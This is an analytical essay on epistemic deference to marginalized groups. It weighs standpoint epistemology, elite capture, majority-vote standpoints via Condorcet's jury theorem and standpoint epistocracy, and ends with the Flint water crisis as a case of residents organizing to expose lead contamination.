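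### A duty with exceptions

Pearlman and Williams, in *Why You Ought to Defer*, make the most detailed case for deference. In their main example, a non-binary customer tells a café owner that mermaids and aliens are a harmful way to mark an all-gender bathroom. They think the owner ought to defer even if the customer gives no reasons. More generally, they think outsiders ought to defer when a member of a marginalized group testifies about their own marginalized experience. This duty is defeasible, meaning that a strong enough opposing reason can cancel it.

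The owner can defer in two ways. She defers epistemically if she trusts the customer and therefore believes the sign is harmful. She defers actionally if she takes the sign down in response to what the customer said, whether or not she believes it.

Pearlman and Williams argue that epistemic deference is reasonable if the listener justifiably believes that the speaker knows more about the matter, has no good reason to reject the claim, and ought to trust the speaker. The knowledge requirement is easy to meet. If a passenger falls ill on a plane with no doctor aboard, a flight attendant should follow a vet's instructions, because the vet knows more than she does. Similarly, the customer only has to know more than the owner about what non-binary people experience.

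Pearlman and Williams take their account of testimony from the philosopher Richard Moran, who argues that someone who sincerely tells you something takes responsibility for its truth. They compare giving this assurance to making a promise. Following the philosopher Berislav Marušić, they add that a listener who trusts the speaker treats the question as settled, though new information could still change the listener's mind.

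This shows only that the owner may defer. Pearlman and Williams think she also has a moral reason to, because refusing would be disrespectful. She would fail to credit what the customer knows, or fail to treat the customer as someone who can make moral claims on her. Since dominant groups have a long history of ignoring people like the customer, another refusal would add to an existing injustice.

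Actional deference requires less. Suppose a friend who has lied about a related matter says that a teacher molested her at school. Pearlman and Williams think you might reasonably not believe her, but you should still comfort her and warn her if a film you've picked contains sexual violence. The café owner's case is easier because she loses only a joke if she takes down a harmless sign.

Several things can defeat the duty to believe:

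- The listener has good evidence that the claim is false or that the speaker is unreliable.
- Members of the group broadly agree on the opposite view. The listener should then at least suspend belief, and might adopt the group's view.
- Equally trustworthy members contradict one another, in which case the listener has no duty to believe any particular one.
- The speaker has absorbed prejudice against their own group, like a gay man who says that gay people should resist their desires.
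- Trauma has affected the testimony in a specific way, for example by erasing the speaker's memory of the event. Having been through something traumatic isn't enough.

### Believing first and investigating afterwards

Saint-Croix's *Privilege and Position* (2020) defends a minimal version of standpoint epistemology and models it formally in modal logic. In a passage that Tilton and Toole quote, she writes that inquirers must include people who occupy the relevant standpoints and treat their contributions "with deference". Her reason is that outsiders sometimes lack evidence about what an experience is like (phenomenal evidence).

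Chamberlain (2024), in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, argues that even philosophers, who are expected to take nothing on trust, should defer to marginalized people's testimony. In 2022 he helped teach a ten-week philosophy course in an English men's prison. A prisoner he calls Nick told him that in several years inside he had never been offered a boiled egg, and that this was a real injustice. Chamberlain believed him, although he couldn't fully explain why it was unjust and suspected that the kitchen had sensible reasons. He thinks people outside prison underestimate a deprivation like this because they imagine it as part of their own lives, where it would be trivial, while Nick experienced it on top of everything else that prison had taken from him.

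Chamberlain disagrees with Pearlman and Williams about whether marginalized people can generally give reasons for their testimony. He points out that before anyone had the concept of sexual harassment, women could feel that something was wrong without being able to say what. A philosopher who demanded an argument before believing them would have dismissed a true complaint. Women developed the concept by talking to one another.

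Chamberlain supports this with experiments by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose participants condemned offensive acts but couldn't say why. This evidence is awkward for Chamberlain, because Haidt had designed the acts to be harmless. People who are wrong about an injustice may be just as unable to explain their view as people who are right, so a listener can't tell from this inability whether a speaker is right. Chamberlain relies more on history, arguing that disabled people, not philosophers, recognized the wrongs of institutional care, and that philosophers generally understood injustices to other groups only after trusting their members.

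He adds malice and prejudice to the list of defeaters. In an example he adapts from the philosopher Karen Jones, Peter is bad at spotting sexism, and his female flatmates tell him that the other men in the house are sexist. Peter should believe them. But if the women kept accusing only non-white men, Peter should remember the racist stereotype of such men as sexual predators, and perhaps suspend belief while he found out more.

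Chamberlain wants philosophers to start by trusting that an injustice exists, and then examine it with the people who reported it, in programs lasting years. He accepts that they will sometimes discover there was no injustice. This is a weaker form of deference than the café owner's, because she would treat the matter as settled.

### Can outsiders know?

Tilton thinks that much of the enthusiasm for deference rests on a mistake, which she calls the strong epistemic disadvantage thesis. It holds that people in dominant positions face strict limits on what they can know about oppression they don't experience, that they can't overcome these limits, and that what they miss is important. She derives it from two claims that some standpoint theorists make:

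1. Only marginalized people can achieve the corresponding standpoint.
2. People without that standpoint can't know certain important things.

Tilton rejects the first claim, and her main evidence is a comparison between two white feminists. In 1975 Susan Brownmiller published a groundbreaking book on rape that, as Angela Davis pointed out, relied on the racist myth of the Black rapist. Gerda Lerner had criticized this myth three years earlier and explained how it also harmed Black women. Brownmiller's race helps explain why she missed this, but Lerner was also white and saw it, so being white can't have made it impossible to see.

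Tilton also objects to the thesis on political grounds. If men can't understand sexism, nobody can blame them for failing to, and they can even get credit for admitting their limits. She quotes the philosopher Kate Manne, who explained her book's focus on straight, white women partly by saying that her privileged position would make her botch anything wider. Tilton adds that the thesis would silence many marginalized academics. Those who succeed in academia usually gain status and money, so on some questions they would count as privileged people who can't know the answers. Táíwò makes a similar point about himself, but he never claims that he couldn't find out.

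The philosopher Lidal Dror argues that oppressed people tend to know more about oppression because they tend to have more relevant experience and more motivation to understand it. But he thinks outsiders can generally gain the same knowledge, except in some cases where what the experience feels like matters. According to Vanello (2025) in *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness*, Dror's reason is that oppression is wrong largely because of objective facts, such as unequal treatment or restrictions on people's freedom. Since outsiders could learn these facts, Dror holds them responsible for not knowing them.

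Vanello agrees about responsibility but thinks Dror's approach leaves something out. A historian may know far more than any survivor about what caused the Holocaust, but the historian's testimony couldn't plausibly replace the survivors'. Survivors can say what it means to build a life around having been wronged in that way, and the pain of such a life is part of what made the Holocaust evil. Vanello doesn't claim that this knowledge makes survivors better informed overall.

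Tilton's argument is a much weaker objection to Pearlman and Williams than it might seem. If no outsider could know whether the sign was harmful, the owner would owe the customer pure deference, since she would have no other way to find out. But Pearlman and Williams only require the customer to know more than the owner, as the vet knows more than the flight attendant, who could in principle have studied medicine. They come closer to the strong thesis when they explain why outsiders need not understand what they believe. They say non-members can't fully understand the moral reasons because some of the experiences are inaccessible to them. If Dror and Vanello are right, only part of the reasons is beyond the owner's understanding, and she could learn the rest.

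### What habitual deference costs

Tilton and Toole argue that habitual deference is harmful even if the speaker is right. They first object that it ends inquiry. Writers on ignorance usually blame arrogant people for not looking further, but Tilton and Toole think people who habitually underestimate themselves stop looking too.

They also worry about the people receiving deference. If only marginalized people are supposed to be able to answer questions about oppression, they have to answer all of them. Pearlman and Williams have the opposite worry, that listeners who insist on reasons make marginalized people do unpaid and often painful work. Both worries seem justified. A non-binary person might get tired of being asked to judge every sign in town, and just as tired of explaining each judgment. The owner could spare them both tasks by reading what other people have already written, and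 Pearlman and Williams say that outsiders are responsible for educating themselves.

The third problem with deferring is that it makes people less useful allies. Pearlman and Williams imagine an employee asking the owner why she is removing the sign. She can say only that a customer told her it was offensive and that she believes the customer, which may not convince him. Tilton and Toole add that she probably won't recognize the same problem elsewhere. If she doesn't know what was wrong with the mermaid, she might put a similar joke on the menu.

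In reply, Pearlman and Williams say that the owner and her employee can research the question online, as long as they aren't trying to undermine the customer's testimony. That lets them defer and still be curious, but it rules out some useful research. Someone who looks only for explanations of why the customer is right will have trouble discovering that most non-binary people disagree.

Tilton and Toole's example of a good ally is Grandfathers for Yes, a group of older men who campaigned to repeal Ireland's constitutional ban on abortion. Tilton and Toole think telling these men to keep quiet would have wasted their influence on other men their age. The example shows that outsiders can be valuable advocates, but it doesn't show how these men formed their views. Some may have started by deferring to a daughter's testimony.

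People can follow others' lead on a cause and still explain it themselves. In *Epistemic Solidarity and Deference*, on the Blog of the APA, Brooks Kirchgassner describes Rising Up Angry, a Chicago group that published a newspaper from 1969 to 1975. The group organized white youth to support causes led by other groups, including a grocery boycott in solidarity with the United Farm Workers, and argued for those causes in its newspaper. Kirchgassner concludes that solidarity sometimes requires deference, but that deference alone is never enough.

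### First-hand reports and claims about a group

Táíwò objects instead that deference rewards whoever appears to fit a category, whatever that person has lived through. A speaker at AAP (2026), a philosophy conference, argued that epistemologists use "deference" to mean deferring to someone because of her expertise, experience or evidence. On this view, the failures Táíwò describes come from deferring to superficial markers of identity rather than from deference in the epistemologists' sense.

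That is largely right about the definition, but it doesn't remove the practical problem. A listener usually can't see what a stranger has experienced, so she has to guess from what she can see. Helen thought she was deferring to relevant experience when she called Táíwò.

How strongly the objection applies depends on what the speaker is claiming. If the customer says, "That sign made me feel like a joke," they are giving a first-hand report, which can be true even if every other non-binary person in the city loves the sign. Being rich, famous or a professor of gender studies wouldn't make the customer any less of an authority on how they felt. But if the customer says, "Signs like that hurt non-binary people," they are making a claim about a group. Their own reaction is one piece of evidence for that claim, and its strength depends on how closely they resemble other non-binary people.

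Pearlman and Williams state their duty in terms of first-hand experience, but their main example goes further. "The sign is harmful" sounds like a report from the customer's life, but if it means that the sign harms non-binary people in general, it is also a claim about people the owner hasn't met. Nick, likewise, is an excellent witness to what he ate and how he felt about it. But when he says that the lack of eggs wrongs his fellow prisoners too, Chamberlain might want to know whether they agree, particularly since men who sign up for a philosophy course may not be typical of the prison.

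Táíwò's objection has little force against believing an individual first-hand report, but it applies again when outsiders put many reports together. Take the invented group of 10,000, in which outsiders hear from 200 of the 1,000 better-off members and 45 of the 9,000 others. Suppose that members have these problems:

| | Better off | Worse off | Whole group | Members heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
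| Colleagues have insulted them | 60% | 20% | 24% | 129 of 245 (53%) |
| They struggle to pay rent | 5% | 40% | 36.5% | 28 of 245 (11%) |

If the people they listen to describe their own problems truthfully, outsiders will hear more than four times as many stories about insults as about rent, even though rent is the more common problem in the group as a whole. An outsider could rightly believe every story and still misjudge what the group needs most. Táíwò complains that conversations about justice have moved from working conditions to attention and respect, which may be an example of this.

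### Should being unrepresentative cancel the duty?

Pearlman and Williams accept part of Táíwò's objection. If a wealthy Black colleague describes discrimination she has faced at the top of her profession, they say, you should listen to her but not assume that her experience represents all Black people's. They add that listeners have a duty to seek out members of the group in other circumstances. But their defeaters don't include the speaker being unrepresentative.

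They seem right to leave it out for first-hand reports. The colleague's wealth is no reason to doubt that a client mistook her for a secretary. If it were, listeners could dismiss almost anyone, because nearly everyone who gets a hearing differs somehow from the group members who don't. They could dismiss a professor by saying "You're a professor, so you can't speak for poor people", even when she had been speaking only for herself.

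If a speaker is unrepresentative of her group, that should count as a defeater for her claims about the group. It makes her testimony weaker evidence than it appears, but unlike a consensus against her, it isn't evidence that she is wrong, since she may have reported the group's view accurately. How much weaker depends on the question, so the listener should ask whether the difference between the speaker and the rest of the group would plausibly affect their answers.

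The existing defeaters can't help her with this, because an owner who has spoken to one non-binary customer doesn't know whether other non-binary people agree. If she searches online, she will mostly find people who write about such things, and they are also a selected group. The defeater about consensus therefore works best for listeners who already know a group well, and they have the least need to defer.

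Actional deference makes the problem more serious. Pearlman and Williams think the duty to act on testimony can remain even when believing it isn't justified, and elite capture does most of its harm through what people do with money, jobs and policies. The café owner can replace the sign cheaply and put the mermaid back later, but a city that closes a shelter on one advocate's word can't reverse the decision so easily. The duty to act on unverified testimony should therefore weaken as mistakes become more harmful and harder to reverse, and the people harmed are often the members nobody has heard from. Pearlman and Williams allow for this, because they think stronger moral reasons can override the reason to act.

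### Special weight

Tilton and Toole would have listeners include marginalized people and give their testimony special weight instead of deferring to them. Listeners could then still ask questions and disagree. Tilton and Toole think a claim may deserve this weight particularly when it surprises the listener. This applies whatever the claim's politics, so a marginalized speaker who challenges a view most progressives share deserves the same attention, even if she turns out to be wrong.

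Giving testimony special weight doesn't avoid the selection problem, because moving part of the way toward a biased source brings in part of its bias. In the invented group, 66% of members supported a policy but only 37% of those heard did. Suppose an outsider would have guessed 50% and moves halfway toward the view of the heard members. Her new estimate is 43.5%, which is 22.5 points too low. That is better than the 29-point error from full deference, but worse than the 16-point error she started with. If she would have guessed 20%, special weight improves her estimate to 28.5%, but full deference would have been more accurate.

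Inclusion has the same difficulty, because somebody has to decide whom to include. Tilton and Toole's proposal has the advantage of leaving the question open for the listener. If she learns that most of the people she heard were well off, she can still adjust her estimate or look for others. Someone who has deferred has no particular reason to keep looking. But Tilton and Toole don't tell the listener to check whether the speakers were well off, and they concede that it is difficult to work out whose testimony to take seriously.

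Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024), a blog post about how to conduct inquiry, offers a more specific rule. If all you know about two people is that one belongs to an oppressed group and the other to a dominant one, you should ask the first about oppression, because she is more likely to know. But group membership is only a proxy for the experiences, incentives and contacts that make someone well informed, so once you learn about those directly, you should mostly rely on them instead. If two people belong to the same racial minority and one has escaped discrimination, perhaps because she is very wealthy, you should ask the other.

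Under this rule, Helen would have asked Táíwò where he grew up before offering him the story. Such questions would help a listener find someone who has lived through the relevant events, but they wouldn't tell her what the rest of the group thinks. A tenant who has been through an eviction can describe it accurately and still want something different from most evicted tenants. To learn what most of them want, the listener would have to ask many more tenants, and not just those who were easiest to reach.

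## Should the majority view of a marginalized group replace its spokespeople?

If a few tenants can't establish what most tenants want, an outsider could defer to the majority instead of to any particular speaker. Bright (2024) defends this idea in *Duboisian Leadership through Standpoint Epistemology*, defining a marginalized group's standpoint as its most popular view on a question, the one that would win a vote of all the affected and marginalized people. Nobody has to hold the vote, but a claim about the group's standpoint is true only if the view it attributes to the group would win.

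In the invented group of 10,000, 66% of members support the policy, but most of the 245 members whom outsiders hear from oppose it. Bright would have outsiders defer to the majority standpoint and treat the 245 as a poor guide to it.

The proposal takes its name from W. E. B. Du Bois, the Black American sociologist and civil rights leader. Bright's model of a good leader is someone like an effective union representative. She may privately think a strike is a mistake, but if the members want one, her job is to put their case to the employer. To do this well, she only needs to know what the members think and be willing to argue for it, whatever her own opinion.

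### Who decides what counts as an achievement

Bright drops the achievement thesis, the claim that people have to earn a standpoint through struggle. Milanovich quotes his complaint that achieving a standpoint comes to mean agreeing with "what people with humanities Ph.Ds already think".

Suppose a professor claims that the standpoint of Black Americans favors fewer police patrols. On Bright's definition, the 2020 Gallup survey is strong evidence against this claim, since only about a fifth of Black respondents wanted fewer. If she accepts the achievement thesis, she can reply that the rest haven't achieved the standpoint yet. No survey could then prove her wrong, and the people she claims to speak for would have no way to correct her.

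Bright calls this kind of theorizing "car window sociology", a phrase he takes from Du Bois. Morris (2017) explains that Du Bois meant sociology based on casual observation, like what someone sees from the window while speeding past.

Used in this way, the achievement thesis is another selection filter. Immigration law and school admissions affect who gets into the room, and this filter lets listeners discount people who have already spoken there.

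### The jury theorem

Bright also needs a reason to think that the majority is likely to be right, and he gets it from a theorem about voting by the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet. According to Schamberger's *The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy*, the classical version of Condorcet's jury theorem is that, under certain conditions, the probability that a majority reaches the correct decision approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. *Condorcet's Jury Theorem in Contemporary Epistemic Conditions* lists the conditions as independence, competence and sincerity. A voter is competent if they are more likely to be right than wrong.

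Take three people choosing between two answers, each with a 55% chance of being right. The chance that all three are right is 0.55³, or 16.6%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or 40.8%. A majority is therefore right 57.5% of the time, slightly more often than any one of them. The advantage grows with more voters, but if each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, so does the disadvantage:

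| Voters | Majority right, if each voter is right 55% of the time | Majority right, if each voter is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The theorem explains why Bright applies standpoint epistemology to groups. If disadvantage makes people only slightly better at judging questions about their own oppression, an outsider has little reason to defer to any one of them but excellent reason to defer to the majority of a thousand. Bright's argument doesn't depend on any member being an expert or on consciousness-raising.

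But the same arithmetic applies to privileged people. If a thousand landlords were each right 55% of the time about evictions, their majority view would also almost always be right. If most landlords and most tenants disagree on a yes-or-no question, at least one of the two groups almost certainly fails the theorem's conditions. Standpoint theory gives some reason to suspect that the landlords fail them, because tenants have seen more evictions and have more reason to understand them. The theorem can't replace that argument, which is about what the two groups know.

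The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer. Schamberger considers accounts on which, roughly, a political decision is correct because of moral facts that hold whatever anybody thinks (moral realism), a society's conventions (conventionalism) or what the majority favors (majoritarianism). If majoritarianism is right, the majority's view is correct by definition, and outsiders don't need a theorem to establish that the majority is reliable. Similarly, a union representative who only has to report whether members want a strike needs only an accurate count. The theorem matters when outsiders defer to the majority about whether something is true, such as whether a new housing law will reduce evictions.

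People don't always vote on that question even when asked it. *Condorcet's Jury Theorem in Contemporary Epistemic Conditions* raises the problem that voters who expect to gain from an option may choose it even if they consider it poorly supported. A tenant might vote for a law that protects her own lease while doubting that it helps tenants in general. Her vote is good evidence of what she wants but much weaker evidence of what the law will do.

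### When people stop judging independently

The figures in the table depend on voters making up their own minds. Suppose a group has 1,001 members, and each adopts the opinion of one of eleven columnists, who have 91 followers each. Each columnist is right 55% of the time, so each member is too. But the vote contains only eleven separate judgments, so the majority is right about 63% of the time instead of over 99.9%. If the columnists come from the group's elite, a vote of all its members will reproduce the elite's opinion and make it look like everyone's.

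Discussion can also reduce independence. People who talk mainly with others who already lean their way tend to end up with more extreme views, an effect called group polarization. Bright combines research on polarization with the jury theorem and Du Bois's ideas about how oppressed people come to know things, and concludes that there is often a "surprisingly cogent" case for deferring to the simple majority. The case may not always apply, because the conditions could hold for one group but not another, or for the same group on one question but not the next. Secret ballots wouldn't guarantee independence, because voters can have adopted the same opinion from others before they vote.

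### Milanovich's reply

Milanovich agrees that a standpoint should reflect what members of a group actually believe, but thinks an account of it should do more than report those beliefs. Standpoint theorists also wanted to explain where people's beliefs come from, including beliefs that help keep them marginalized, and the majority view alone doesn't explain this.

One objection is that marginalized people can share the errors of their society. Milanovich mentions misinformation, pseudoscience, nationalism and corporate advertising as sources of these errors. A majority might think less of its own group, or hold a prejudice against another marginalized group. Bright's definition would make that prejudice the group's standpoint, and his leader would have no basis for challenging it.

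The jury theorem strengthens this objection. Suppose members are right 60% of the time on four out of five questions, but only 35% of the time on the rest, where the dominant ideology misleads them. Their average is still 55%, but a majority vote of 1,001 members will be right on only about 80% of the questions, and adding more voters won't raise that figure. The majority will be wrong on almost all the questions where ideology misleads members, which are the ones where standpoint theorists most wanted to help people see past the prevailing ideas.

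Milanovich also objects that a list of beliefs doesn't explain how people came to hold them, so the beliefs can look more fixed than they are. Milanovich develops Toole's example of Elsabeth, a student who uses a wheelchair. In an accessibility survey, Elsabeth reports that her college building isn't accessible and suggests specific improvements. Like the woman on the mobility scooter, she knows this from her social location, but Milanovich doesn't think her answers yet amount to a standpoint.

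Elsabeth is unlikely to ask the college to knock the building down and start again. She probably knows what construction costs and how hard it is to get even small changes, and she can predict that the college would dismiss a larger request. So if the college surveyed every disabled student, it would learn what they thought they could get, which may be much less than they need. A survey about doors and elevators would also miss what Elsabeth might learn by working through the problem with others. She might come to see her shame about her body as something society has imposed on her. She might also notice that many trans students need safe and accessible bathrooms too, and campaign with them.

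The example is good evidence that a count of current opinions can leave out something valuable. It's less effective against Bright's charge of elitism, because Elsabeth reaches these conclusions herself, whereas the charge concerns cases where a theorist reaches them for her and she disagrees.

Milanovich replies that Bright has too rigid an idea of what achieving a standpoint involves. On the classical view, people keep developing a standpoint and can revise it, so they don't have to accept a fixed set of beliefs. Many feminist standpoints are possible, and today's need not match those of the 1970s. An analysis that doesn't fit group members' experience fails as a standpoint, because it can't be critical if it gets the facts wrong. Milanovich admits that the theory alone can't prevent people from using it to exclude others.

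This makes achievement less dogmatic but doesn't settle who judges whether an analysis fits. If most members of the group reject an analysis, its supporters can give it up, which gives the majority a veto much like the vote Bright wants. Or they can attribute the rejection to ideology, as Bright feared.

### Criticism or counting

Each side is right about a weakness in the other's view. Someone has to criticize the ideas a group has absorbed, and the people with the time and training to do it are likely to be among its better-placed members. Giving every member's view equal weight takes away those members' special authority, but the majority view will include any mistake that most members share.

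How much this matters depends on how often members are right to begin with. Suppose the 1,001 members meet in eleven consciousness-raising groups, and everyone in a group ends up with the same view, which is right 60% of the time. A majority of the eleven groups is then right about 75% of the time. If members had started out right 45% of the time, this is a huge improvement on a majority that was almost always wrong. If they had started at 55%, the same discussions have done serious damage, because the independent majority was almost always right. (Real discussions wouldn't remove every difference of opinion, so the damage would usually be smaller.)

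To find out which case applies, a researcher would have to measure how often members are right about their oppression. That requires already knowing the right answers, and the critics and the majority disagree about what those are.

A partial solution is to hold the vote after the critics have had a chance to persuade people. The critics can say whatever they like about ideology, but they can't declare that the group agrees with them until it does. But the voters would be less independent than Bright's theorem requires, and the critics would sometimes lose when they were right. This proposal also leaves open who chooses the critics. Still, an elite that has to persuade thousands of people has less power than one that can rule out their objections.

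Majority voting also has a problem that better information might not solve, which is that a group's majority can mistreat a minority within it. Cohen studied Black leaders who distanced themselves from gay men and drug users with AIDS. If most Black Americans had shared those leaders' attitudes, a vote among them would have given the same result. Bright limits the vote to people who are affected as well as marginalized, so he might count only the votes of those at risk from the disease. That could reverse the outcome, so whoever defines "affected" would have a great deal of influence over the group's standpoint.

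### Giving the least privileged more power

Keeling (2025), in *Standpoints, Knowledge, and Power*, keeps the achievement thesis and proposes a political system based on it. Epistocracy would give political power to those who know most about politics. Its best-known recent defender, the philosopher Jason Brennan, would let people vote only if they passed a test of basic knowledge, probably including economics and political science. He compares being governed by an ignorant electorate to being tried by an incompetent jury, which nobody should have to accept. He expects that those who passed a test he designed would be disproportionately white, well-off, educated and male.

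Keeling thinks Brennan has picked the wrong kind of knowledge. Bad political decisions do the most damage to marginalized people, through imprisonment, poverty and lack of health care, and she blames much of this on voters and politicians who don't understand oppression. In her "standpoint epistocracy", power would go to people who do. Belonging to a marginalized group wouldn't be enough, because they would also have to have reflected on their experience. She considers several versions:

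- a voting exam that community groups design, with long written answers
- a government made up entirely of people with this knowledge
- an unelected "House of Epistocrats", similar to Britain's House of Lords, which would work alongside elected politicians and might have a veto.

She tentatively prefers the last as a starting point. Her main claim is that if a society gave up democracy for epistocracy, it should choose this form. She also defends replacing democracy, but only as a bolder and more tentative suggestion.

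Keeling cites Táíwò's point that listeners usually defer to unrepresentative members of marginalized groups, and she doesn't want a house filled with the few professional politicians who are Black women. She would recruit from community groups instead of universities, and notes that people can learn to reflect on their lives from friends, podcasts and social media. House members who lack technical knowledge could commission research from economists and other specialists.

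But somebody would still have to certify the members. Keeling suggests that the body itself might do this, or an independent committee of community groups with standpoint competence. Either way, people who already have the qualification would decide who else has it, and she doesn't explain who would certify the first of them. Brennan thinks the general public could decide what counts as competence, but that would be awkward for Keeling, who argues that much of the public lacks the relevant knowledge.

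She would also have someone reassess members periodically, because holding power might weaken their standpoint. Reassessment is a sensible precaution against members losing touch, but it could also be used to remove dissenters. A member who came to favor more police patrols might be told that holding office had changed her, when in fact she had listened to her neighbors. Bright's worry about who recognizes achievement becomes much more serious when recognition brings a veto over legislation.

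Keeling says that a group like the Black Lives Matter movement would help make up her epistocracy, and cites its proposal to move money from policing and prisons into education, housing and mental health. Many Black Americans may agree with the proposal, but if most disagreed, Bright would have outsiders defer to the majority, while Keeling could still give the activists the final say.

The voting exam has another drawback. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* argues that taking away people's votes for incompetence would also devalue them in public discussion. Keeling uses a similar argument against Brennan, but it also applies to her own exam. A cleaner who failed it would lose her vote, and the state would have officially declared that she doesn't understand her own oppression.

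### Estimating a vote that nobody holds

Bright's proposal avoids certification, but someone still has to find out how the hypothetical vote would go. A union can hold a ballot, and its members can replace a representative who misreports the result, but most marginalized groups can do neither. A leader who claims to know the majority's view is again a spokesperson, with a stronger claim on everyone's deference. If she bases her estimate on the 245 members whom outsiders usually hear, it will be the opposite of the majority's view.

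Her estimate also depends on the question she imagines being put to a vote, as the two Gallup surveys on policing illustrate. If most members have never considered the question, she would have to guess what they would think after learning more, and she could easily guess that they would agree with her.

When members do have settled opinions, though, a small random sample can be enough to estimate the majority view. If an editor picked just eleven of the 10,000 members at random and asked about the policy, a majority of the eleven would support it about 87% of the time. She would usually do better to call those eleven than to talk to all 245 people with a platform. But to pick members at random, she would need a list of them. A union has one, but nobody keeps a list of everyone who has been evicted, and the people hardest to trace are often those whom outsiders already fail to hear.

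## What does Táíwò propose instead, and would it escape capture?

An editor who polls eleven random members learns what the group thinks, but the members gain no power over what happens next. Táíwò's alternative to deference, constructive politics, is meant to give them some. In the essay, Táíwò asks people to pursue specific results instead of worrying about whether they are complicit in injustice. He also asks them to build institutions that gather information and shift money and power, not just attention, and to be accountable to people who aren't in the room yet.

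The last demand seems hard to meet, since absent people can't complain. Táíwò doesn't give a procedure for meeting it in the essay, but he says in an interview, Jacobin's *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò*, that organizers who ask people to take risks owe it to them not to order them around. His main example, the water crisis in Flint, Michigan, is more informative.

### How Flint's residents exposed the lead

Michigan took over Flint's finances in 2011 because the city was heading for a $25 million deficit. To save money, officials switched the city's water supply from Detroit's system to the Flint River on April 25, 2014. They didn't treat the river water to stop it from corroding pipes, so lead got into the tap water.

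Residents soon complained about the water's color, smell and taste. According to CNN's *Flint Water Crisis Fast Facts* (2026), the city twice told people to boil their water that summer because of bacteria. In October the local General Motors plant stopped using city water because it might corrode engine parts. The plant bought water from a neighboring township instead, which most households couldn't do.

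One resident, LeeAnne Walters, had high lead levels in her water and couldn't get officials to help. A federal official referred her to Marc Edwards, an engineering professor at Virginia Tech, who taught her over the phone in April 2015 how to sample her taps. Federal rules require action at 15 parts per billion of lead, and Virginia Tech Magazine's *They did nothing to deserve this* reports that the lowest of her 30 samples contained 300.

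Miguel Del Toral, a water specialist at the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), wrote a memo about high lead levels in the city, and Walters passed it to a reporter at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Táíwò dates the leak to July 2014, which is a year too early. The memo, *High Lead Levels in Flint, Michigan* (Del Toral, 2015), is dated June 24, 2015, and the ACLU reporter broke the story on July 9, 2015, according to a timeline by the news site Bridge Michigan. The later date makes the residents' part more impressive, because they had been complaining for over a year before the public saw any federal document that supported them, and that document relied on tests of a resident's water.

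The state's environmental department denied there was a problem. Its spokesman, Brad Wurfel, said on the radio that anyone worried about lead "can relax", and wrote in an email that community groups were "keeping everyone hopped-up and misinformed". The department relied on the city's tests. A city passes if at least 90% of its samples are at or below 15 ppb, so with 60 samples, up to six can be higher. Leaving out one or two high samples can turn a fail into a pass. Táíwò says the department failed to count two. Bridge Michigan reports that the department excluded Walters's sample because she had a filter for the whole house.

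In August 2015, Virginia Tech sent 300 sampling kits to Flint. Metro Times' *Power by the people* describes the organizer Nayyirah Shariff in a church basement, surrounded by the kits. Local groups handed them out, and residents filled them at their own taps. Residents returned 277, of which 269 were valid, according to Flint Water Study's *Lead testing results for water sampled by residents* (2015).

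By the end of the month, the laboratory had analyzed 72 samples, and 20% had more than 15 ppb of lead. The homes weren't a random sample, so the results couldn't show how common the problem was, but about 14 dangerous taps were enough to give residents reason to worry. In September, a study by Mona Hanna-Attisha, a doctor at a Flint hospital, found that lead levels in children's blood were rising. State officials admitted the problem in early October, and Flint returned to Detroit's water that month.

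The state had fifty trained scientists and could have discovered much of this itself. Its health department's records showed a spike in children's blood lead in the summer of 2014. One epidemiologist there wrote in July 2015 that the spike needed further investigation, but colleagues attributed it to the season. Flint's residents had lacked experts who would take their complaints seriously until they allied with Virginia Tech. A task force appointed by the governor later placed primary blame on the state in its *Final Report* (Davis, Kolb and colleagues, 2016).

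### Pipes and payments since 2020

When Táíwò wrote his essay, he thought the replacement of Flint's lead pipes was in its final stage, but it took another six years. Local activists and religious leaders had sued, and a 2017 settlement required the city to replace the pipes by 2020. Michigan Public's *The decade long effort to replace Flint's lead service lines is complete* (2026) reports that the program had met all its court obligations by July 2026, after crews inspected about 31,000 pipes and replaced roughly 11,000. In August the city announced that no active lead pipes remained. The water has met federal lead standards since 2016, but many residents still don't trust it.

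Compensation has been slower. The state and other defendants agreed in 2020 to a settlement that came to about $626 million. Michigan Public's *People are slowly claiming their shares of the Flint water settlement* (2026) reports that 64.5% of it is for people who were six or younger during the crisis. The first payments, made around the start of 2026, were for property damage. By late November, children who were six when the city switched its water had turned 18. The administrators were only then beginning to send award letters for about 4,400 claims by people who are still minors, according to WVPE's *Thousands of Flint water settlement claimants may learn award amounts this week* (2026).

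No jury heard the criminal case against the former governor and eight other people. The state's Supreme Court threw out the charges in 2022 because prosecutors had obtained them from a judge who had no power to issue them (ABC News, *Michigan AG releases Flint water crisis report*, 2026).

The settlement has some protection against elite capture. Its rules fix each category's share, so the campaign's leaders can't award themselves more, and no property can receive over $1,000. But the paperwork adds a new filter on who gets paid. Carmody (2026), in *Incorrect social security numbers and other issues threaten hundreds of Flint water*, reported in October that hundreds of people could lose their share because they hadn't completed it. People with unstable housing or little help with forms are probably at greater risk.

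Flint is one case, and Táíwò chose it because the residents won something. Groups elsewhere may have built similar alliances and lost without many people hearing of them. The residents also benefited from a leaked memo, a persistent reporter and a doctor with access to blood tests, so it is hard to tell how much the alliance achieved by itself.

### Who builds the new rooms?

The Raven's reviewer accepts Táíwò's diagnosis but thinks he leaves unclear who should carry out the remedy. Táíwò writes of "the rooms history has built for us", as if nobody in particular had built them. The reviewer replies that individuals built the old rooms and that the new ones "need to be built by someone". If Táíwò leaves out who built the old rooms and why, his readers can't learn from the past who might bring about change.

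This is a fair complaint about the general theory, but the Flint case partly answers it. Walters tested her water and leaked the memo, Shariff organized the sampling, and Del Toral risked his standing at the EPA. Táíwò could say that constructive politics starts with whoever has a problem and can find allies.

Those people are unlikely to be typical, though. The Raven's reviewer praises Táíwò's account of Lilica Boal, who ran a school for the party fighting Portuguese rule in Guinea and Cape Verde and wrote a curriculum that reflected her students' lives. She came from a middle-class family and had studied in Portugal. The filters that put Táíwò on the phone with Helen also help determine who has the education, time and contacts to start an institution.

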